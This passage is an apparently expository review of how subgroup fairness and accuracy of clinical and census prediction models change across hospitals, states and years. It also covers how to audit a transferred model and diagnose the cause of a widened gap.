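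| Intensive-care stay over three days | Patients without Medicare | Patients with Medicare | 39.8% → 45.6% | −3.4 | −5.8 |
| Unemployment | People with high-school education or more | People with less | 3.4% → 5.2% | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| Raised blood lead in children | Families above 1.3 times the poverty line | Families at or below it | 2.9% → 8.0% | −5.1 | −5.1 |

The lead-exposure task shows most clearly how accuracy can mislead. All 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran were 97.1% accurate for better-off children and 92.0% accurate for poorer ones, the same accuracy they would have had by flagging no child at all. A screening questionnaire with these results would be useless for both groups, but its accuracy would make it look like an excellent tool with a modest fairness problem.

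The disability task has the largest drop in the table and by far the largest change in the frequency of the outcome. XGBoost, one of the boosted-tree models, was 80.5% accurate for people without a disability and 66.1% accurate for people with one. Its advantage over the best constant prediction hardly changed, from 2.9 points over always predicting "no" in the first group to 2.5 points over always predicting "yes" in the second. The model was still systematically wrong about many disabled people, probably because disability can itself qualify a person for public insurance, a rule that no model could learn from data without disabled people.

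Deaths after intensive care are the only case in the table where accuracy fell by more than the change in frequency would suggest. The 6.3-point drop is for LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, whose advantage over the constant answer shrank from 3.1 points to 0.7. But CatBoost, a third model of the same kind, lost only 4.2 points, and its advantage shrank from 1.9 to 1.6. The source test set had 890 patients, so LightGBM's high starting accuracy may have been partly luck. The records come from MIMIC-III, a database from a single Boston hospital, which makes the result even harder to generalize.

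The 1.3-point drop in accuracy on the unemployment task also understates the change. Few people in either group were unemployed, so the error rate started low, and it rose by nearly half, from 2.7% to about 4%.

### What the frequency of the outcome explains

Gardner and colleagues examined this pattern across all 15 tasks. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's accuracy in the target from its accuracy in the source and from the squared difference in prevalence:

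$$\text{Acc}_{\text{target}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Acc}_{\text{source}} + \beta_2\,(p_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{source}})^2$$

The two quantities together accounted for about 99% of the variance in target accuracy (R² = 0.993). Source accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.81 with target accuracy, which corresponds to about two thirds of the variance. The squared difference is 0.002 for the diabetes task and 0.170 for the disability task. (The published table of these values lists 0.0332 for diabetes and 0.0022 for hypertension, but the outcome frequencies show that the two are swapped.)

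The 99% result is less conclusive than it sounds because the regression uses only 15 differences in prevalence, and the methods have similar accuracies within most tasks. Its hundreds of points therefore contain far less independent information than their number suggests. The regression also does not show why prevalence changed, and an outcome shift can raise it too. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop in accuracy and their measures of covariate shift or outcome shift, but they describe these measures as approximations.

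The choice of tasks probably strengthened the pattern. In all 15 tasks, the outcome's frequency was closer to 50% in the target than in the source. Always giving the more common answer is least accurate at 50%, and yes-or-no prediction is usually harder there for any model. The researchers selected for drops in accuracy, which made them likely to choose divisions of this kind. Accuracy could just as easily rise in a target where the outcome was rarer, without the model becoming any better for the people there.

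The C-statistic avoids much of this problem, because a pure prevalence shift does not change it. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured it on three of the TableShift tasks. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are pretrained on many other datasets, and most can make predictions on a new table without further training. For nine such models, the C-statistic fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the target population. The drops were largest in the lead task and smaller in a task about repaying home-equity loans.

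The order was reversed for accuracy. The boosted trees lost 22.6 points in the loan task, where the frequency of the outcome rose from 25.5% to 56.9%, but only 5.1 points in the lead task. The comparison is between different models, and the C-statistic for lead is imprecise because the source test set contained only about 43 children with raised levels. Still, the C-statistic suggests that the models were worse at ranking poorer children by risk, which the accuracy figures could not have shown.

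### Census models in different states and years

The American Community Survey allows a more systematic test because it asks the same questions in every state and every year. Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from it, covering income, public health insurance, employment, commuting time and whether a young adult had moved house. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

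They trained boosted trees on the income task in one state and tested them in all 50. Both accuracy and the demographic parity gap between White and Black people varied substantially between test states, and either could improve or get worse. They then adjusted the thresholds for each racial group so that the model satisfied demographic parity in the training state, but the same model could still violate it in other states. This is expected because the mix of jobs, schooling and hours within each group differs between states.

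In newer work with the same survey, Kim and colleagues measured the variation by moving income models between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. For each sensitive or other binary attribute, they divided people into four groups by the attribute and by whether their income was above the threshold, then took the lowest of the four accuracies. Everyone in a group has the same outcome, so the group's accuracy is the model's sensitivity or specificity for people with one value of the attribute. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would score zero on this measure.

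| Tested in | Trained in | TabPFN, worst group | XGBoost, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Massachusetts | Arizona | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| Michigan | Michigan | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| Michigan | Massachusetts | 71.9% | 72.0% |
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Arizona | Michigan | 59.1% | 59.0% |

In Massachusetts, a TabPFN model trained in Arizona had lower sensitivity than a local one, by 15 points for the worst group and 5 points on average across groups. In Michigan, a model from Massachusetts was 8 points better for the worst group than Michigan's own. A plausible explanation is that high incomes are more common in Massachusetts, so a model trained there predicts a high income more readily and misses fewer high earners in the subgroups where they are rare. If so, its specificity will be somewhat lower. The figures for the two models are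 nearly identical, so the pattern seems to come from the states rather than the choice of model. Because these figures are averages over several attributes, it is unclear whether the worst group was defined by race, sex or something else.

The effect of a fairness method also depends on the state. Ding and colleagues found that adjusting thresholds to achieve demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. Learning fair representations, a method that re-encodes the features before training, reduced the gap by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. A developer who tested either method in a single state could therefore misjudge its effect elsewhere.

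Training a separate model for each state gave somewhat better results than training one for the whole country:

| Income model | One national model: accuracy | One national model: parity gap | State models: accuracy | State models: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
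| Adjusted thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The gap is the White share minus the Black share. The figures are national totals, so a large gap in one state's model could offset an opposite gap in another's.

Models transferred better across years than across states. Ding and colleagues trained income models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the demographic parity gap and the gap in true positive rates stayed essentially constant, with or without a fairness method. They did not explain why. A country's population changes little in four years compared with the differences between, say, Mississippi and Massachusetts, and the period did not include a recession. Stability over these years is therefore weak evidence that a model would remain equally fair through a sharp change in employment or incomes.

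A gap can be large even if it is stable. In the 2018 income data, with 1.6 million people, boosted trees identified 66.5% of the White people who earned more than $50,000 and 51.7% of the Black people who did, a gap of 14.8 points. In 1994 data with about 50,000 people, the gap was 11.5 points. The two tasks differ slightly, since $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of incomes in 1994 and at about the 63rd in the 2018 data, but a training set more than 30 times larger did not remove the gap. More data cannot correct errors that arise because the recorded features do not determine a person's income.

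### Mortality models in different hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and ways of recording data, so we might expect more variation between hospitals than between states. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used data on 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital and tested it at the other nine. The inputs were age, whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and 12 measurements from the first 24 hours, such as vital signs and laboratory results, but not race. They used 1,631 stays from each hospital so that sample size would not affect the comparison.

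The study compared false negative rates between a minority group, which combined African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, and a majority group of everyone else. The threshold was the test hospital's mortality rate. The study repeated the analysis with four regions of the country, using 5,000 stays from each.

| Measure in the test population | Between hospitals: median (middle half) | Between regions: median (middle half) |
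|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Gap in false negative rates | 9.3 points (4.6 to 16.8) | 4.0 points (1.8 to 7.4) |
| Gap in calibration slopes | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.29) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.17) |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. Most of the models made this error at a new hospital. The C-statistic fell by a median of only 0.018 from its value at the home hospital, and in at least a quarter of cases it rose. It fell more for models from the hospital with the most stays, by a median of 0.087, so a developer cannot assume that a model from a large centre will transfer well.

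The gaps between racial groups did not vary with the other measures. A pair of hospitals could have a good C-statistic and a wide gap in false negative rates, or the reverse. The model missed a larger share of deaths among minority patients in some pairs and among majority patients in others. The researchers conclude that a hospital must check subgroup performance separately, because the standard measures will not reveal a problem.

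The true differences between hospitals are less certain, because the measured gaps are based on few deaths. Suppose that 6% of the 1,631 patients die, that a fifth of them belong to the minority group, and that the model misses 30% of deaths in both groups. The minority group's false negative rate is then calculated from about 20 patients. Although the true gap is zero, the measured gap would exceed 7 percentage points in either direction in about half of such samples. With 5,000 patients, that 7-point figure would fall to between 4 and 5 points. These values are close to the medians in the study, so sample size could explain much of the variation between hospitals and much of the improvement from pooling them into regions.

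The study's estimates are also uncertain. When a model moved from the Midwest to the West, the minority group's false negative rate was 6.4 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval ran from −7.7 to 17.4. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients, of whom perhaps three to seven died. A hospital that tests a model on so few people can easily find a serious gap that does not exist or miss a real one.

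### Results for newer tabular and language models

Tabular foundation models have become strong competitors to boosted trees since TableShift appeared, but there is much less evidence about how they perform for subgroups after a shift. Loza and colleagues did not run the diabetes task or report results by race, sex or age. Models with a higher C-statistic in the source generally had a higher one in the target too, as with accuracy for older methods. No model kept its full performance consistently across the three tasks.

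*End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an attempt to run TabPFN's second version on all 15 TableShift datasets. Ten had so many rows that the model ran out of memory, and three were inaccessible. Only the voting and home-equity loan tasks remained for a full comparison, so this work did not settle how TabPFN handles the shift by race in the diabetes task either. TabPFN's third version processes rows in chunks and needs much less memory, which may make the diabetes task feasible to run.

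Fairness results for these models on census data usually combine several subgroups. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers 120 tasks, one for each combination of the five American Community Survey problems, three sensitive attributes (gender, age and race) and eight states. Its main fairness figures are averages over all 120, so readers can easily compare methods but cannot see whether a model has a larger gap by race than by age. Overall accuracy on census income has improved little. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports 80.8% for a foundation model without a fairness method, while the boosted trees of Ding and colleagues had reached 79.7% on national data, although the samples differ.

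Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested whether TabPFN's pretraining protects it when the training data under-represent a subgroup. A model pretrained on simulated causal processes might rely less on accidental patterns in a biased sample. In the Adult data, they removed 70% of a group of women who worked long hours, to simulate reluctance to report income. They then compared training on 500 people from the remaining data with training on 500 people from the complete data.

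| Adult data, gaps averaged over race and sex | TabPFN, complete | TabPFN, biased | Logistic regression, complete | Logistic regression, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Demographic parity gap | 16 points | 23 points | 13 points | 21 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 29 points | 34 points | 25 points | 37 points |

TabPFN lost its accuracy advantage, and its gaps widened about as much as those of a much simpler model, though its equalized odds gap widened somewhat less. When the researchers removed minority students with high test scores from data on law students, TabPFN's equalized odds gap shrank from 49 points to 33, and a random forest's shrank from 33 to 23. Biased sampling can therefore widen or narrow a gap, and pretraining did not reliably prevent these changes. The researchers introduced the bias artificially, and the averages again combine race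 and sex.

Language models can also make predictions from census records. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) describes a method that turns each person's survey answers into a short text, asks a model a question such as whether the person's income is above a threshold, and uses the model's probability for each possible answer as a risk score. The scores were strongly predictive but widely miscalibrated. Instruction-tuned models were overconfident, while untuned models were too uncertain on multiple-choice questions. These findings cover 2024 models and calibration across the whole population, so they give little indication of how a current model would perform for a particular subgroup in a new state.

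In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report results by subgroup for health records, but without a change of population. They trained a neural network on clinical notes, vital signs and demographic data from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital, then tested it on other patients from the same database. The C-statistic was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between predictive value and sensitivity, was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. The model performed significantly better for White than for Black patients, but its performance did not differ significantly between men and women.

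The area under the precision-recall curve makes the racial gap look much larger than the C-statistic does, partly because of base rates. A model that guesses at random has a precision-recall area equal to the prevalence of the outcome. Mortality was 9% among Black patients and 13% overall, so the same quality of ranking would produce a lower area for Black patients. Their score of 0.45 is five times the chance level, and the score of 0.62 for White patients is nearly five times the chance level if their mortality was close to the overall rate. The C-statistic still differs by 0.03, even before the model is moved to another hospital.

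## Testing a model on a new population and finding the cause of a gap

Subgroup gaps vary so much between places that a hospital cannot work out its own gaps from published studies. It needs to test the model on its own patients, ideally before anyone acts on the scores. It should decide what to measure before it sees any results, because with enough subgroups and measures it will find a large gap somewhere. If a gap remains after allowing for chance, the hospital should look for the cause before choosing a remedy, since a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

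### Choosing subgroups and a measure

Race, sex and age are the usual subgroups, but an audit limited to them can miss gaps by insurance, income or housing. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on simulated patients with 15 such attributes. The equalized odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) averaged 51 percentage points by insurance and 3 points by sex, so an audit of sex alone would have passed a model that failed badly for some insurance groups. The researchers built these differences into the data, so the sizes are not estimates for real patients.

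The measure should match the harm that a wrong score can do. Roy and colleagues work this out for three hospital models:

| Model | What staff do with the score | Most serious error | Measure to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | Arrange early appointments and home nursing | A patient who needs help goes home without it | False negative rate |
| Sepsis alert | Order blood tests and antibiotics | Treatment starts late | False negative rate at a fixed rate of alarms |
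| Death in hospital | Choose a level of care and discuss the aims of treatment with the family | The probability is wrong in either direction | Calibration |

For sepsis, the alarm rate needs to be held constant because a model can catch more cases simply by raising more alarms, and staff start to ignore alarms when there are too many. For mortality, doctors and families use the predicted probability itself, so a model that ranks patients correctly but overestimates the risk for everyone in one subgroup by 10 percentage points can still lead to the wrong treatment.

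The choice for readmission assumes that a false alarm only wastes resources. If nurses can make only a fixed number of visits, a false alarm for one patient can also keep another from getting one, so the hospital should report false positive rates too.

The average calibration error can be low even when the error at some scores is serious. In the simulation, the average error within a subgroup was about 7 points, but the error in the worst of ten score ranges averaged 34 points. Part of this difference is probably due to chance, since the typical subgroup had only about 300 patients across the ten ranges.

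### Drawing the sample

Collins and colleagues advise testing a model on data that represent the people the hospital will use it for, and warn that data chosen only because they are available can mislead. For example, a readmission audit that used data from one well-documented ward, or counted only returns to the same hospital, could give a false picture of some subgroups.

Missing records distort an evaluation most when the chance that a record is missing depends on both the outcome and the subgroup. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the data include 80% of the people without the outcome in each subgroup, but only 50% of those with the outcome in the first subgroup and 25% in the second. If the true risk at a given score were 40% in both subgroups, the observed rates would be 29% and 17%, so correct scores would look far too high, especially for the second subgroup. Sensitivity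 would still be right if the chance of a missing record depended on nothing else, because it is calculated within each subgroup using only people who have the outcome.

Schrouff and colleagues suggest an observational period in which the model runs but does not influence care. This matters for readmission because if the model's predictions prompt follow-up that keeps some patients from returning, those patients would look like false alarms.

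### Sample size and intervals

Sensitivity depends only on the people who have the outcome. If n people in a subgroup have it and the model flags a share p of them, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and 50 people, this gives 0.80 ± 0.11. The table extends the calculation to the gap between two subgroups of equal size. Its last column shows the smallest true gap that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

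| People with the outcome, per subgroup | People needed per subgroup at 10% prevalence | Interval for sensitivity | Interval for the gap | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | ±11 points | ±16 points | 22 points |
| 200 | 2,000 | ±5.5 points | ±8 points | 11 points |
| 500 | 5,000 | ±3.5 points | ±5 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.5 points | 5 points |

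If a subgroup makes up 10% of discharges, the hospital needs about 5,000 discharges to find 500 people in that subgroup, of whom 50 will return. Enlarging the comparison group cannot make the interval for the gap narrower than the ±11 points that come from the smaller group. Collins and colleagues note that many validation studies are too small even to assess overall performance.

The simple formula fails when the counts are very small. If the model flags all three people who have the outcome, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The Wilson interval, which Pfohl and colleagues use for calibration curves, runs from 44% to 100%.

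A hospital may also want to know whether a gap is larger than it was in the source population. This comparison uses four estimates (two subgroups in two populations), so with 50 positive cases in each, the interval for the change is ±22 points. The source figures should come from people who were not in the training data. Collins and colleagues fitted mortality models to small samples of trauma patients and tested them on the same patients. The C-statistic ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, while a model fitted to all 20,207 patients had a C-statistic of 0.815. If a hospital compared its own results with such inflated figures, it would see a decline that the move did not cause.

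When the source data come from several hospitals, the developer can train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. The results show how much performance normally varies between hospitals, which makes it easier to tell whether the new hospital is unusual.

Testing many subgroups creates false findings. If none of 20 tested gaps is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. Schrouff and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Either correction makes small gaps harder to detect.

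A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of fairness unless the sample was large enough to detect a gap that matters. In the simulation by Roy and colleagues, the gap by age averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had about 30 positive cases, and the smallest detectable gap was 33 points. An audit report should state the smallest detectable gap next to each measured gap.

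### Intersecting subgroups and missing attributes

Combining attributes quickly makes the subgroups small. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 subgroups. A hospital with 5,000 patients and a 10% return rate would average about 12 returns per subgroup, and the interval for a sensitivity of 80% would be about ±22 points.

In the same simulation, the combination of race and insurance had the largest average gap, at 70 points. But its smallest subgroup had only about three positive cases, and the formula for the smallest detectable gap gave 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap. The 14 subgroups also form 91 pairs, so the largest gap would be wide even if the model treated everyone alike. A hospital should choose a few intersections in advance, such as older Black women if it has reason to worry about them, and set a minimum number of positive cases. It can report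 groups below that minimum as untested, or pool data with similar hospitals.

Missing attributes add uncertainty that the usual intervals leave out. Suppose 80 patients recorded as Black returned and the model flagged 64 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Another 40 patients who returned have no recorded race, and the model flagged 20 of them. The true sensitivity for Black patients could be as low as 64/100 = 64%, if only the 20 unflagged patients are Black, or as high as 84/100 = 84%, if only the 20 flagged patients are. The hospital can report this range without guessing anyone's race.

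Guessing race from names or addresses usually makes a gap look smaller than it is. If 20% of the people assigned to each of two groups belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6.

### Estimates before outcomes are known

A new hospital can compare its patients' features and the share flagged with the source's as soon as the model runs, but it may wait months for outcomes. Until then, it can estimate error rates by reweighting source patients. In the earlier covariate shift example, the share of younger patients with a high score rose from 20% to 40%, so each high-score patient in the source counts as two and each low-score patient as 0.75. The 80 returns that the model caught become 160, and the 80 that it missed become 60. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 160 out of 220, or 73%, which is the correct value for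 the new population.

The same method fails in the outcome shift example, where follow-up halved the risk of high-score patients. The features have the same distribution in both hospitals, so every weight is 1, and the method still estimates a sensitivity of 50% when the true value is 33%. Chen (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, adds that weighting works poorly when the two populations do not overlap or the data have many features. Estimates from unlabelled data can help a hospital decide where to collect outcomes first, but they cannot replace those outcomes.

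### Testing what changed between sites

Suppose a gap has widened by more than chance would explain. Comparing each variable between the two hospitals will not identify the cause, because a change in one variable, such as age, alters many others. Schrouff and colleagues designed a test that separates a direct change from its knock-on effects:

1. Draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. For example, age affects past illnesses, and both affect treatment.
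2. Take one variable, U, and list its direct causes, written pa(U).
3. If U has no causes in the graph, compare it directly between the sites.
4. Otherwise, train a classifier to predict a patient's site from pa(U), and use its probabilities to weight the patients so that pa(U) has the same distribution at both sites.
5. Compare the weighted average of U between the sites with a t-test, and repeat this on resampled data to make the result more stable.
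6. If a difference remains, conclude that the site affects U directly, and repeat the process for the next variable.

Formally, with S for the site, the hypothesis under test is

$$P(U \mid \text{pa}(U), S=0) = P(U \mid \text{pa}(U), S=1)$$

and the weights are proportional to 1/P(pa(U) | S).

Suppose heart disease affects 10% of younger and 30% of older patients at two hospitals. If 20% of patients are older at the first hospital and 60% at the second, the overall rates are 14% and 22%. After weighting both hospitals to an equal mix of younger and older patients, the rate is 20% at each, so age explains the whole difference. If heart disease instead affected 40% of older patients at the second hospital, the weighted rates would be 20% and 25%, and something besides age must also differ.

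When U is an image or has thousands of values, the researchers first reduce it to the output of a model that predicts the outcome. This makes the test feasible, but the test cannot detect changes in U that the output doesn't reflect. The test also compares only averages, so it can miss a change in how widely values vary.

The researchers checked the procedure on skin-condition data. When they compared random parts of the same dataset, the test wrongly detected differences 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. They then removed some younger acne patients, which raised the average age of the acne cases by about 10 years. The test correctly detected changes in age and in the conditions, and no change in the images.

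### An intensive-care model in cardiac units

In the most complete example, Schrouff and colleagues used MIMIC-III records to move a model of long intensive-care stays from general to cardiac units. The model is a neural network that uses data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a stay will last more than three days. The source population was 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target population was 10,442 patients in the two cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues tested the model on 10% of the source patients and on the cardiac patients.

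| Accuracy | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| Age 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Age 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| Age 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Age 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, so a conventional check would have found no problem. But the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and cardiac units, so an audit that recorded only its size would have missed that the disadvantaged age groups had changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were 5 points behind the youngest group in the general units but slightly ahead of it in the cardiac units.

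The increase in the sex gap could easily be chance. The researchers report how much accuracy varied across ten retrained copies of the model, which does not measure how much it would vary with different patients. Based on the numbers of patients, the uncertainty in the sex gap is roughly ±4 points in the general units and ±1.6 points in the cardiac units. The 4.4-point improvement for patients aged 45 to 64 is less likely to be chance. If they made up a third of each test set, chance could account for a change of about 3.5 points in either direction.

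The researchers then applied their test to each variable in the causal graph:

| Variable | Causes balanced first | Difference between units |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | None | Yes: cardiac patients were older and more often men |
| Past illnesses | Age, sex | Yes, for 5 of 30 conditions |
| Treatments | Age, sex, past illnesses | Yes |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | Age, sex, past illnesses, treatments | Not significant (p = 0.45) |
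| Stay over three days | Age, sex, past illnesses, treatments | Not significant (p = 0.18) |

The five conditions included peripheral vascular disease, liver disease and solid tumours. Many patients had no record of illnesses from before their admission, which made many of the other tests in this group invalid.

The two non-significant results do not rule out a change. A classifier could tell which type of unit a patient was in from their age, sex, illnesses and treatments with 87% accuracy, so the two types of unit had few similar patients to compare, and the weights for those patients were unstable. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the test for length of stay may have been too weak to find a difference, and they recommend using the method to find possible problems, not to certify that a relationship is stable.

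The conclusions also depend on the graph, which here omitted the reason for admission, so the analysis could not balance it. Roy and colleagues show that a diagnosis can fail when the analyst suspects the wrong variables. Their method replaces one group's values for the suspected features with another group's and measures how much the predictions change. It classified all 144 simulated cases correctly when the analyst chose the right features, but with the wrong ones it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and the output gave no warning of the failure.

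### A repair that failed

As mentioned earlier, when Schrouff and colleagues equalized odds across age groups in the general units, the equalized odds gap in the cardiac units grew. The adjustment reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. A hospital that adopted the adjusted model in its cardiac units because of its results in the general units would therefore have widened both gaps.

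For example, suppose sensitivity in the source is 60% for middle-aged patients and 80% for older ones, so the developer lowers the threshold for middle-aged patients until both reach 80%. The difference this corrects exists only in the source. In the target, the original thresholds would have given 75% for middle-aged patients and 70% for older ones. The lower threshold raises the middle-aged figure to, say, 90%, which widens the gap from 5 points to 20.

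More varied training data did not close the gap between age groups in the skin-condition study either. The researchers roughly doubled the training set by adding cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The model's overall accuracy in Colombia moved closer to its accuracy on the source data, but the gap between adult age groups in how often its first choice was correct remained about 11 points. The new clinics differed from the Colombian ones in other ways, including which conditions their patients had.

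### Comparing similar people across subgroups

The test by Schrouff and colleagues compares two sites. Pfohl and colleagues compare subgroups within one population, to find out whether a gap remains among people who are similar in some chosen respect. They call that respect V, which can be the features, the outcome or the risk score. For subgroup a and a performance measure m, such as whether each prediction was correct, they calculate

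$$T_a = E[m \mid A=a] - \frac{E[w\,m]}{E[w]}, \qquad w = P(A=a \mid V)$$

The first term is the subgroup's actual performance. The second is the performance of the whole population, weighted to match the subgroup's distribution of V. If T is zero, the difference in V explains why the subgroup's performance differs from the population's.

In the earlier example with two scores, the model was 80% accurate for younger patients and 65% accurate for older ones. In both age groups, it was correct for 40% of patients with a high score and 90% of those with a low score. Older patients make up 500 of the 700 people with high scores and 500 of the 1,300 with low scores, so the weights are 0.71 and 0.38. After weighting, half the population has a high score, the same share as among older patients, and accuracy is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. T is zero, so the 15-point gap arises only because older patients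 are more likely to have high scores.

If 20% of the older patients with low scores return, instead of 10%, accuracy for older patients falls to 60%. The weighted population figure is 63.1%, so T is −3.1 points. A low score now corresponds to a different return rate in each age group. The difference would be −5 points if older patients were compared with younger patients alone, but it looks smaller here because the weighted population includes the older patients.

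The choice of V determines what the comparison tests. With V = X and a group-blind model, a nonzero T is evidence that people with the same features have different risks in different subgroups. With V = R, it is evidence that people with the same score have different risks in different subgroups. Pfohl and colleagues tried both on Californian census data and found that features explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance.

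However, a poorly fitted model can pass this test. Suppose difficulty walking raises a patient's risk of return to 40%, but the model gives patients with this difficulty a score of 10% because the training data contained few of them. If 40% of older and 10% of younger patients have difficulty walking, the model will miss 160 of their returns per 1,000 older patients and 40 per 1,000 younger ones. Among people with the same walking ability, the model makes the same errors at every age, so T is zero after controlling for features. Walking ability explains the gap, but a better model would remove much of it.

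Controlling for the score can hide a model's failure to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients within a group. For example, a model could give younger patients accurate individual scores but give every older patient the older group's average risk of 25%. It would be calibrated in both groups, so T would be zero, but with a threshold of 30% it would flag no older patients, even those who needed help. The hospital can look for such faults by training a stronger model on local data and checking whether the subgroup's errors fall.

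The features can also result from unfair treatment. If one group has fewer recorded diagnoses because its members have had less access to doctors, comparing people with the same records will hide part of that unfairness.

### Dividing a change in performance into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use weighting to divide the change in a model's error rate between source and target into three parts. They first define a shared population, made up of the kinds of people who are common in both places. If people with features x have frequency p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target, their weight in the shared population is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). With e for the error rate at given features, the change in error is

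$$\underbrace{E_{\text{shared}}[e_{\text{source}}]-E_{\text{source}}[e_{\text{source}}]}_{\text{more difficult patients}}+\underbrace{E_{\text{shared}}[e_{\text{target}}-e_{\text{source}}]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}+\underbrace{E_{\text{target}}[e_{\text{target}}]-E_{\text{shared}}[e_{\text{target}}]}_{\text{unfamiliar patients}}$$

A hospital can apply this to one subgroup at a time. The following numbers are for older patients in an invented example.

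| Older patients | Share in source | Share in target | Share in shared population | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk unaided | 80% | 40% | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Walk with help | 20% | 40% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Cannot walk | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 50% |

The error rate rises from 13% in the source to 30% in the target. In the shared population, it is 15% using the source's error rates and 20% using the target's. Of the 17-point increase, 2 points therefore come from more difficult patients, 5 from changed outcomes and 10 from unfamiliar patients.

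Each part of the gap suggests a different remedy. If the new population has more of the hard-to-predict patients already represented in the source data, the developer can retrain the model with more weight on those patients. If outcomes have changed for people with the same features, the model needs local outcome data or a feature that explains the change. If the new patients are unlike those in the source data, someone has to collect data on people like them.

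Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether a person has a job, using 2018 census data. They deliberately left out education, trained the model in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the loss to changed outcomes, with a standard error of about 1 point. It attributed 0.8 points to people whose employment was harder to predict and 1.4 to unfamiliar people, each with a standard error of about 0.7. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

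Cai and colleagues also created shifts by age. When they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, almost all of the 17-point loss came from unfamiliar people. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only over-represented in the training data, reweighting the existing data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. But the decomposition still attributed 5.2 points of the loss to unfamiliar people and only 2.0 to more difficult ones, so a developer who took it literally might have paid for new data unnecessarily. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between these two parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

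The decomposition requires some overlap between the populations and works only for measures that are averages over individuals, so it does not apply directly to the error rate of the worst subgroup or to the C-statistic. It can also make a poorly fitted model look better than it is, because "more difficult patients" means patients for whom this model makes more errors, and another model might handle them well.

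Decomposing the average performance gap can also miss the people who are worst affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a readmission model whose accuracy falls from 85% at one hospital to 83% at another. That small drop could come from a 20-point drop for a tenth of the patients and no change for the rest. The paper's method searches for any subgroup, defined by its features, in which covariate shift or outcome shift has increased the model's error. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum increase in error to look for.

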